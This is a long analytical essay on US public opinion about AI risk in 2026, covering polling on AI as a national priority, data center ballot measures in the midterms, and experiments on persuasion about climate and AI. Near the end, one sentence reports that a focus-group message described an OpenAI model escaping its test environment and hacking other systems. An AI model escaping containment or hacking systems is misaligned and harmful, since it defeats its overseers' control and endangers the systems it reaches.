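Almost none of this support appears in answers to open-ended questions. Gallup (2026) found that "advancement of computers/technology" never got above 1% from November 2025 through September 2026. The September survey began on the first of the month, so Gallup probably conducted many of the interviews before Amodei's appeal, and an October or November reading might be somewhat higher. *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave an estimate of 1.15% for the end of 2025,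 and Gallup recorded 1% that December.

Pew Research Center (2026) ran the most useful comparison of formats, because it gave two versions of one question to separate parts of the same sample. In the open version, 2% named technology or AI, the same share as crime and more than education or the environment, which had 1% each. The other version listed the economy, immigration, foreign policy, healthcare and education, and let people write in something else. Too few people wrote in AI for Pew to report a figure. The economy got 47% in this version, compared with 27% in the open one, and healthcare got 19%, compared with 4%.

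Part of that rise came from the 27% who didn't answer the open version or weren't sure. When given a list, these people see only the issues the pollster thought of, so a new issue can lose support just because it isn't on the list yet.

Blue Rose found in early 2026 that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. The two results are compatible because an issue near the bottom has more room to rise. The ranking predates September's warnings, and the firm has a commercial interest in telling Democrats that a new issue is taking off, though that interest is unlikely to explain the low rank.

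AI ranks low even though many Americans hear a lot about it. In a June survey of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy, 48% had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for healthcare costs and access. Yet in Gallup's survey that month, 3% named healthcare and less than half a percent named technology. Narrative Strategies used an opt-in sample, but the gap is large. Much news about AI concerns new products, share prices and homework, and people can read it every day without seeing a reason to call AI a national problem. Research on agenda-setting suggests that attention raises priority, but presumably only attention to AI's dangers would do so.

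### Could the coding hide worries about AI?

As with climate change, people could have AI in mind and still give Gallup an answer that belongs in another category, such as jobs, the cost of living or corporate greed.

In Gallup's September table, 1% of respondents named unemployment, 1% named wages, and less than half a percent named corporate corruption. Even if all of these answers had really been about AI, adding them to the technology category would give only about 3%. Including everyone who named the gap between rich and poor would raise it to about 5%, half the share who named immigration. AI could reach double figures only if a good part of the 13% who named the cost of living also had AI in mind.

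Many of those people had other reasons, and drivers paying more for gasoline were unlikely to be thinking about data centers. Khatib reports that energy prices were 20.4% higher in September than a year earlier, and that gasoline prices rose 9.1% that month, while the US was at war with Iran.

Worries about AI don't appear to be counted under unemployment either. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. If those workers had been answering the open question with "jobs", the unemployment category should have grown in 2026. It was 3% in March and 1% in September, a difference that may be noise but shows no sign of a rise.

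Blue Rose argues that voters experience AI and the cost of living as a single threat from an economy rigged for the elite. If so, sorting their answers into "prices" and "technology" would split one worry in two. Blue Rose's data don't establish this, because the firm asked about affordability and AI in separate questions, and people can be unhappy about both without connecting them. The link is better documented for electricity. According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, many people connect data centers with higher electric bills and living costs, and candidates have combined the two into one story.

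How Gallup codes answers matters least for *loss of human control*, in which AI systems suddenly or gradually begin to act or decide in ways people can no longer correct. Fears about jobs and bills fit other categories in Gallup's table, but someone who fears that AI will escape human control would most likely answer "AI" or "technology". The technology category also includes people bothered by smartphones or social media, so its 1% is probably close to the highest possible share of respondents who had loss of control in mind.

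### Loss of control, jobs, misuse and electricity bills

The polls are much less clear about which of AI's dangers people consider worst, because few of them asked people to choose.

| Worry | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (AP-NORC) | About 80% |
| Loss of control | More concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity than about people using AI to harm it (Quinnipiac) | 33% |
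| Misuse | More concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (Quinnipiac) | 52% |
| Jobs | Concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI (Blue Rose) | 79% |
| Jobs | Concerned that they or a relative will lose a job to AI within a year (Blue Rose) | 56% |
| Jobs | Workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete (Gallup) | 27% |
| Electricity costs | Data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs (Pew) | 38% |

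When AP-NORC asked people to rate goals one at a time, they rated protecting workers about as highly as keeping AI under human control. As with other ratings, this doesn't mean people care equally about both.

Quinnipiac made respondents choose between misuse by people and autonomous AI, and 52% chose misuse while 33% chose autonomous AI. The result is easy to understand, since people have much more experience with dishonest people than with rogue machines. It doesn't show that the 33% would rank AI above other national problems, or that the 52% dismiss the risk from autonomous AI. The question also mainly covers sudden loss of control, in which AI agents do harm on their own. Respondents might not think of a gradual loss of control, in which there is no attack but people hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back.

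Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines kill people, but said he could do nothing to control how AI would develop. His answers show how someone can believe in a risk without prioritizing it. One interview is weak evidence, but a person who feels helpless about a danger has a reason not to make it a priority, however large it is.

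Fewer Americans see a threat to jobs when the threat is more immediate and personal. Blue Rose found that 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones appeared, and 56% were concerned about a job in their own family within a year. Only 27% of workers told Gallup that technology might make their own job obsolete, though Gallup asked a different question of a narrower group. Similarly, more people expect climate change to harm others than to harm themselves.

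Mentioning AI also seems to create some concern on the spot. Blue Rose found that 52% of respondents were concerned about a family member losing a job within a year for any reason, while 56% of the same respondents were concerned about a job loss caused by AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since any job lost to AI is also a job lost. The difference is small, but it suggests that naming a vivid cause is enough to make more people say they are concerned.

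The Daily Signal reported that in a Pew survey in January, 38% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% thought they were mostly good. The 38% is well below the figures for jobs and control, but those questions asked whether a possibility concerned people, while this one asked them to judge an actual effect. Opposition is much stronger when the data center would be nearby. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

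### What has changed since 2023

Concern about human survival was already widespread in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a YouGov poll that April, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, 61% said AI could threaten humanity's future. The polls were only about a month apart, so wording alone can apparently produce a 15-point gap. Comparing either figure with Quinnipiac's 73% therefore can't show how much concern has grown, although it has probably grown somewhat.

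Polls that repeat the same question are a safer guide to how opinion has changed. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI's growing role in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed near half through 2025. In Gallup's polling, the share of workers who fear that technology will make their job obsolete fell from 22% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, then rose to 27%. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

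Acceptance of the risk jumped early and has risen unevenly since, but its priority, as measured by the open question, has barely changed. A Gallup table from 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT existed, already shows "advancement of computers/technology" at 1% in one month. Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so the true share could have doubled since then and still appear as 1%. But it can't have grown in proportion to AI itself, which went from a specialist subject to something more than a billion people use.

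### Britain and the European Union

Support for regulating AI is just as high in Britain. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on the technology. It found that 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favored banning the development of AI smarter than humans. Control AI chose the questions, but the 87% is almost identical to Quinnipiac's 86%.

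General unease about AI is lower in much of Europe than in the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about four in ten Britons and three in ten Germans. Many Europeans apparently like the technology and also want rules for it. In a Eurobarometer survey in the spring of 2024, 62% of people in the EU viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% said AI needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency at work.

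These questions all measure acceptance or mood. When Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name an issue themselves, technology wasn't among the leading answers.

### What congressional staff expected

Politicians respond to what they think voters want. In the Punchbowl News survey in spring 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff put "artificial intelligence/data centers" among voters' top three issues. The share was 7% among Democrats and 5% among Republicans. AI came one point ahead of voting rights and democracy but well behind energy, which 14% chose.

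The aides were predicting which three issues would matter most, not how many people worried about AI, and leaving AI out was correct. The 6% figure therefore doesn't show that Congress was out of touch with the 73% who fear for human survival. Nearly all the aides had picked the cost of living, which 48% of registered voters called the top issue on the eve of the election, according to *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026).

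Voters don't clearly prefer either party on AI, so neither has much to lose so far by neglecting the issue. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in September about four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither. That could deter politicians from raising the subject, or tempt them to try to win voters on it before the other party does.

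Punchbowl's question could also miss strong local opposition. An aide who knew of thousands of voters furious about a data center planned for their county could still have been right to leave AI out of the national top three.

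## Data centers in the 2026 US midterms: an AI issue that moved votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The median share for restriction was about 77%, and restriction took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes overall.

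In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 wins for limits in 41 votes. Much of the difference from Lundry's count seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums and Bonatesta three. By Ballotpedia's count, voters approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones, most of them in Ohio, and rejected all 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed data centers. In both counts, the only loss for limits was in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota.

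These towns weren't a random sample of the country, since questions like these mostly reach the ballot where people are already angry, and 260,000 votes is well under 1% of a midterm electorate. But opposition was also high nationally. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community (87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans). NBC News also reported 76%, though the two networks may have used the same poll.

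### A site, a bill and a ballot question

The vote in Wilmington, Ohio, shows how a local concern can turn into political demand. In February the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but voters still overturned all four with about 80% of the vote.

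Wilmington's residents had a particular piece of land to defend and a legal way to reverse their council's decision. Most Americans told pollsters that autumn that AI could threaten human survival, but someone with that fear has no particular place to defend and no local decision to reverse, since a town council can't refuse permission to train a model.

Opposition also rises when the data centers would be closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. So about a quarter of these voters seem to object to a data center only when it would be nearby.

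The local measures differed in how directly they dealt with data centers, so comparing them gives a rough test of what influenced people's votes. Lundry grouped the measures by how direct they were and calculated the average share of votes for restriction in each group.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
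| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Bond requirement for large data centers seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Lundry concludes that voters refuse a data center they can picture, but that votes on procedure are close. The evidence is better for the claim about procedure. The top five rows are within ten points of each other, and the groups are small and come from different states, so their order doesn't mean much. The drop to 51% is harder to attribute to chance, though part of it comes from Harwood, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the average is 57%.

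General rules also affect people who have nothing to do with data centers. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, which passed with 55%, requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had no control over a data center planned for the site of a former power plant unless it adopted zoning, which passed with just 53%. A farmer there could have opposed the data center and still voted no, because zoning would apply to the farm too.

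The wording on the ballot probably mattered less than whether voters knew what was at stake. Measures that used the words "data center" averaged 76% support for restriction, and the nine that didn't averaged 64%. But five of those nine were the general rules, which averaged 51%, so the other four must have averaged about 80%. Those four were most likely Wilmington's rezonings, where voters knew what the land was for.

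Electricity bills gave people a personal reason to object to data centers. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. About 80% of Americans who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their electric bill had gone up, and one in five had cut back on groceries to pay it. Towns can refuse data centers, unlike the other causes of the increase, though data centers may be responsible for only part of it.

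Concerns about water and land united people who seldom campaign together. Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that conservative ranchers and farmers joined environmental groups in opposing large data centers as technology companies looked for sites deeper in the countryside. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity challenged the state's approval of wells for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. An official has to sign a well permit, which gives opponents a specific decision to contest.

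It is less clear how much people knew about the data centers they opposed. In Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues that many Americans now judge data centers from the experience of living near one. But *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (CBS News, 2026) reports that few people in June said they knew a lot about data centers. Direct experience may explain the vote in towns with a project, but it can't explain most of the national opposition.

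A local ballot measure also removes the main obstacle to issue voting, which is party loyalty. A Republican in Ohio could vote to ban data centers and still vote for every Republican candidate. The same voter might have had to vote against their party to choose a member of Congress based on data centers.

### Did it change votes for Congress?

The national polls differ widely on how much data centers influenced votes for Congress, and question format again explains much of the difference.

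| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, late October | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. In the NBC poll, about 90% called government corruption a major factor, and about 90% said so of the cost of living. Nearly three quarters said so of the war in Iran and of immigration enforcement. Because respondents could call every issue a major factor, 56% for data centers is fairly low.

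Respondents to the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, also named the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Roughly half called the cost of living and government corruption crucial to their vote, about twice the share who said so of data centers (EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026)).

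TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much the candidates' positions on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. Only 33% of this half said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the poll and presumably wanted a low number, but that can't explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample. The NBC poll's 56% therefore probably overstates how many voters the issue influenced, and overstates even more how many changed their vote because of it.

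Exit polls also make it easy to mistake the effect of party for the effect of an issue. CBS News found that most people who opposed local data centers voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed them, and those Republicans still mostly voted Republican. Suppose 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans all vote for their own party, and 87% of the Democrats and 62% of the Republicans oppose a local data center. Then 870 of the 1,490 opponents, or 58%, vote Democratic, compared with about 25% of everyone else, even though the issue changed nobody's vote.

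Ohio's Senate race is the best-known case. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. CBS News (2026) reported that opponents of local data centers voted for Brown, but so did younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was doing badly. To decide the result, data centers would have had to move about 2.5% of voters from Husted to Brown, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. That is possible, given that 71% of people in the state favored a temporary ban on new construction in a Bowling Green State University poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A bad year for Republicans could also easily have produced a shift of that size.

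Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). About four in ten voters told the AP poll that they were voting to oppose Donald Trump. With a swing that large, Democrats would have won most of these races without the data center issue, though it may have mattered in a few surprise results, such as the one in the New Jersey district that Aronoff examines.

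Campaign advertising provides some evidence against a large effect. *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Yet Christian Britschgi acknowledges in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that Democrats who made data centers prominent in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggests that Democrats found it hard to stand out because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were the most likely to try the message.

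Candidates' behavior fits Britschgi's explanation. According to *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026), Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were hurrying to join the backlash by August, although less than a year earlier state leaders of both parties had been competing to attract data centers. In Wisconsin, David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, opposed a moratorium until the Republican candidate attacked that position, then supported one. Voters who cared about data centers had less reason to switch parties once both candidates agreed with them, but they had already changed what the next governor promised to do.

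Of the 34 candidates for governor whose victories the AP had called by November 7, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. These positions are the clearest sign of political demand in the campaign, even if no one's vote changed, because candidates only had to believe that voters might punish them.

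### An election about prices or about data centers

Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election, with data centers as the part that voters could see and vote against. On the eve of the election, inflation led YouGov's list of top issues by 19 points. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 38% chose the economy, 27% grocery costs and 10% data centers.

Britschgi argues that the same evidence shows the midterms were an election about data centers. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue, a small share, but one that would have been close to zero in 2024. Britschgi also argues that anger about data centers added to anger about prices, so some of the voters who named the cost of living as their top issue were partly complaining about data centers.

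The two disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both think people mainly fear higher electricity bills. Britschgi's claim about the cost of living would be stronger if pollsters had asked those voters what they blamed for high prices, because gasoline and grocery prices had many other causes in 2026, including the war.

Mansoor, writing for The Intercept, a left-leaning news site, puts more weight on who holds power and describes voters fighting back against technology billionaires. In a TrueDot result that supports this, 28% said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. People in Wilmington and in Ashville, Ohio, also overruled their own officials. In Ashville, voters threw out the village's deal with the developer EdgeConneX.

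Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, sees anger about pollution as well as utility costs, and connects the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental organizers. A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults also found environmental concerns. When opponents of local data centers explained their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The researchers think Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have lost them votes, but the survey measured opposition in August and can't show how anyone's vote changed.

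Fear of AI itself was a smaller part of the opposition. CBS News found that voters' views of data centers were connected to their views of AI. People who dislike AI have little reason to welcome data centers, but a noisy data center could also lower people's opinion of AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. So perhaps one voter in seven worried mainly about AI's dangers, and "harm from AI" includes lost jobs and misinformation as well as loss of human control.

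If affordability is voters' main objection to data centers, opposition should fall sharply wherever a developer agrees to pay for its own power and the grid connections it needs. A vote in Perry, Ohio, offers some support for this. There, 87% of voters approved a rule that requires developers of large data centers to post a bond before they can get certain tax breaks, and doesn't ban any data centers. But this was a single local measure, and people who wanted a ban also had reason to vote for it.

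### What opponents won, and what they didn't ask for

Four of the Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua, Urbana and others banned them completely. But most of the local measures cover a very small area, so a developer refused in Piqua can try the next county. Five technology companies alone expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, so they can afford to move, though delays and lawsuits add to the cost.

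State moratoriums would do more, and Mansoor reports that the newly elected governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas all promised them. Ohio has more than 200 working data centers and ranks fifth among the states in the number of projects. If several large states stopped approving sites at once, companies would have trouble finding other sites quickly, and AI development might slow. But companies might instead build in other states or abroad, where American voters would have no say.

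Neither outcome would regulate the AI itself. A town can ban every data center within its borders without requiring any company to test a model for dangerous behavior, report an accident or keep the ability to shut a system down. Existing data centers would keep running. Slower construction could still give researchers and governments more time to work on human control of AI, but only as a side effect of voters' demand for cheaper electricity and cleaner water. Once voters had those, they would have no particular reason to defend the slowdown.

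The first responses after the election addressed local complaints. Crowley told the AP two days after the vote that proposals included making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support for each project, and protecting ratepayers from the energy costs. The same day, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". A company could follow all of these rules without changing anything about its models.

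Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, expected the winners to try to enact the moratoriums they had promised, and warned that towns would lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Most of the new governors would not take office until January 2027, so their moratoriums were still promises in early December. The AP expected states to get tougher on data centers even if Trump, who had defended them throughout the campaign, blocked action in Washington.

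A Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point lead on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue, so the size of the lead deserves some caution. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that the party now has an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on its agenda in Congress. That may be true of rules on electricity and water, which voters had just shown they would support, but rules on the AI models themselves weren't on any of the 47 ballots.

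## Would convincing the public that AI threatens human control create demand?

In the 2026 midterms, some Americans could vote to reject a data center, but they could not vote directly on human control of AI. Campaigners who want politicians to act on the risk of losing that control often start by trying to convince the public that the risk is real. How well this works depends on how much people's priorities, their votes and policy would change if more people believed the warning.

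Convincing more people of the risk would probably add little demand, because 73% of Americans are already concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same month, only 1% told Gallup that computers or technology were the country's most important problem, so at most about one concerned person in 73 put AI first. If a campaign raised the 73% to 83% and the new believers behaved like the old ones, Gallup's figure would rise by about 0.14 points. It would rise by almost four points if one in 20 of those already concerned came to see AI as the most important problem.

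Persuasion could therefore achieve more by changing how likely people think the danger is, how soon they expect it and where they rank it. People who consider the danger unlikely can still call themselves very concerned. Raising such a person's estimate from 2% to 30% wouldn't change the 73% figure, but it might get them to write to a senator.

### What persuasion achieved on climate change

Researchers have tested this kind of persuasion most thoroughly on climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions, chosen from behavioral scientists' suggestions, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a literary passage instead. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a climate message on social media.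 They could also have real trees planted through the dull task of searching up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points |
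| Willingness to share climate information | Stirring up negative emotions | 12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted | None | None |

The three exercises that did best on the other outcomes all seem to have reduced tree planting. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long the exercises took, five others increased tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to AI, since most people already accept that danger too.

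Writing to a politician is a form of political demand, unlike planting trees. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and invited everyone to write to their representative, then delivered the letters. The most effective message for political action raised a combined measure of letters, petitions and support for climate-friendly politicians by six percentage points. It focused on what people could achieve, describing successful climate campaigns, including the Sunrise Movement's work for the Inflation Reduction Act, and telling people that taking part would make them happier. Follow-up analysis suggested that it worked mainly by convincing people that acting together gets results.

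For letters alone, the most effective message presented protecting the environment as patriotic. In the control group, 41% wrote to Congress, and the message raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would bring the share to about 47%. Ordinary campaigns don't get 41% of strangers to write, but these people were already taking a survey and didn't have to find an address, so the gain would probably be much smaller elsewhere. Only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, too few to show whether any effect lasted.

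Making people care more about future victims may not be enough either. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written in one version as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity. Writing such a letter, as Vlasceanu and colleagues' participants did, may work better than reading one.

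### The gateway belief model and its critics

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed a different route from belief to support in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). In their *gateway belief model*, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change become more certain that it is happening and more worried about it, which increases their support for public action. *The gateway (mis)belief model* applies the same steps to misinformation, which could reduce support by making scientists seem divided.

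The first step has good support. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes several experiments in which a short message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised people's estimates of that agreement. In other experiments, skeptical articles or videos lowered those estimates.

Critics mainly doubt the last step. In 2017 the legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalyzed the original data and argued that the message had changed what people thought scientists believed without meaningfully increasing support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the effect worked indirectly, through belief and worry. Even if that indirect effect is real, campaigners need to know the total effect, which seems to be small. Vlasceanu and colleagues included a message about scientific consensus among their 11 exercises, and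 it raised policy support by at most 2.6 points, the increase from the best exercise.

The model is also harder to apply to AI because AI researchers agree far less. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16%. A campaigner can truthfully say that many experts take the danger seriously, but not that nearly all expect it.

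### What messages about AI have changed

Kestin and Soares also measured how a talk and discussion changed an audience's views of AI risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 61% didn't change their estimate.

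The effect was larger among newcomers. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. People also became somewhat more confident in their answers, which suggests that argument can change certainty as well as concern. But the study had no comparison group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

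The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" rose from 73% to 85%. The statement only placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so agreeing with it doesn't show how people ranked AI against other issues.

Other researchers think extinction is the wrong place to start. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans in sets of four. Each person saw 15 sets and picked the most and least compelling message in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

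Trippenbach and colleagues blame three habits of mind: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which got Americans to think about nuclear war. They argue that it succeeded because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, people may avoid the subject of AI extinction more because they have seen nothing like it than because it is deadly.

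However, a low ranking doesn't show that a message fails. One theme has to come last even if all 18 messages make people more likely to act, and without a control group, the researchers can't tell whether the top-ranked messages had that effect. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger of losing them to political action. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

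In a randomized British experiment in March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so reading about extinction may still have made people more willing to act, even though it scored lowest.

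More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is closer to political demand than anything else in the AI experiments, though it would be more informative if compared with the signing rate among people who had read about no harm. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and harms that were already happening moved people more than later ones. Both findings suggest that data centers are more likely to create demand than a future loss of control.

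Fear may still help build public support for action on AI. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about AI catastrophe raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. A hopeful message increased support for regulation more, partly by persuading people that regulation would work. This fits Goldwert and colleagues' finding that people act when they expect action to succeed.

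Extinction is also only one possible result of losing control, so a warning about AI systems that nobody can correct needn't mention death. A more gradual story did well in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August, researchers tracked the reactions of conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups as they heard various messages. The story began with current problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophe. Focus groups can suggest a good message but can't measure how many votes or letters it would produce.

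None of these AI studies reports whether the message led people to name AI as the country's most important problem or to choose a different candidate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer to politics by asking people to choose between possible AI rules, but a person can prefer one rule to another without basing their vote on either. How long the effects last, and whether they would survive months of opposing advertisements, has also not been measured. The experiments show that messages can change perceived risk and support for regulation, but they provide very little evidence about how people rank AI against other issues, which is where most of the gap between belief and priority lies.

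### Reasons to expect demand

Voters in both parties want rules on AI, which is good political news for people who advocate them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found negligible differences between the parties in June, and more support for required safeguards than for either no regulation or a ban. The institute is an advocacy group, but most of its policy questions present each option with the strongest objection to it, so the results are more trustworthy than those from questions that only ask whether people agree with a statement about safety.

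Agreement between the parties can help a law pass, but it also gives voters less reason to switch sides, as it did with data centers. The agreement also may not last. In 2001 a majority of Republicans blamed human activity for global warming, before Republican politicians spent years attacking climate policy. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Donald Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI, while the most sweeping bill comes from two leading progressives. If this continues, Republican voters may come to see human control of AI as a cause of the left.

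Visible incidents could change the public's priorities much faster than arguments could. COVID-19 rose from absent to the top of Gallup's list in about two months because people were living through it, and visible incidents involving AI are beginning to happen. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that hackers appeared to have used AI in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

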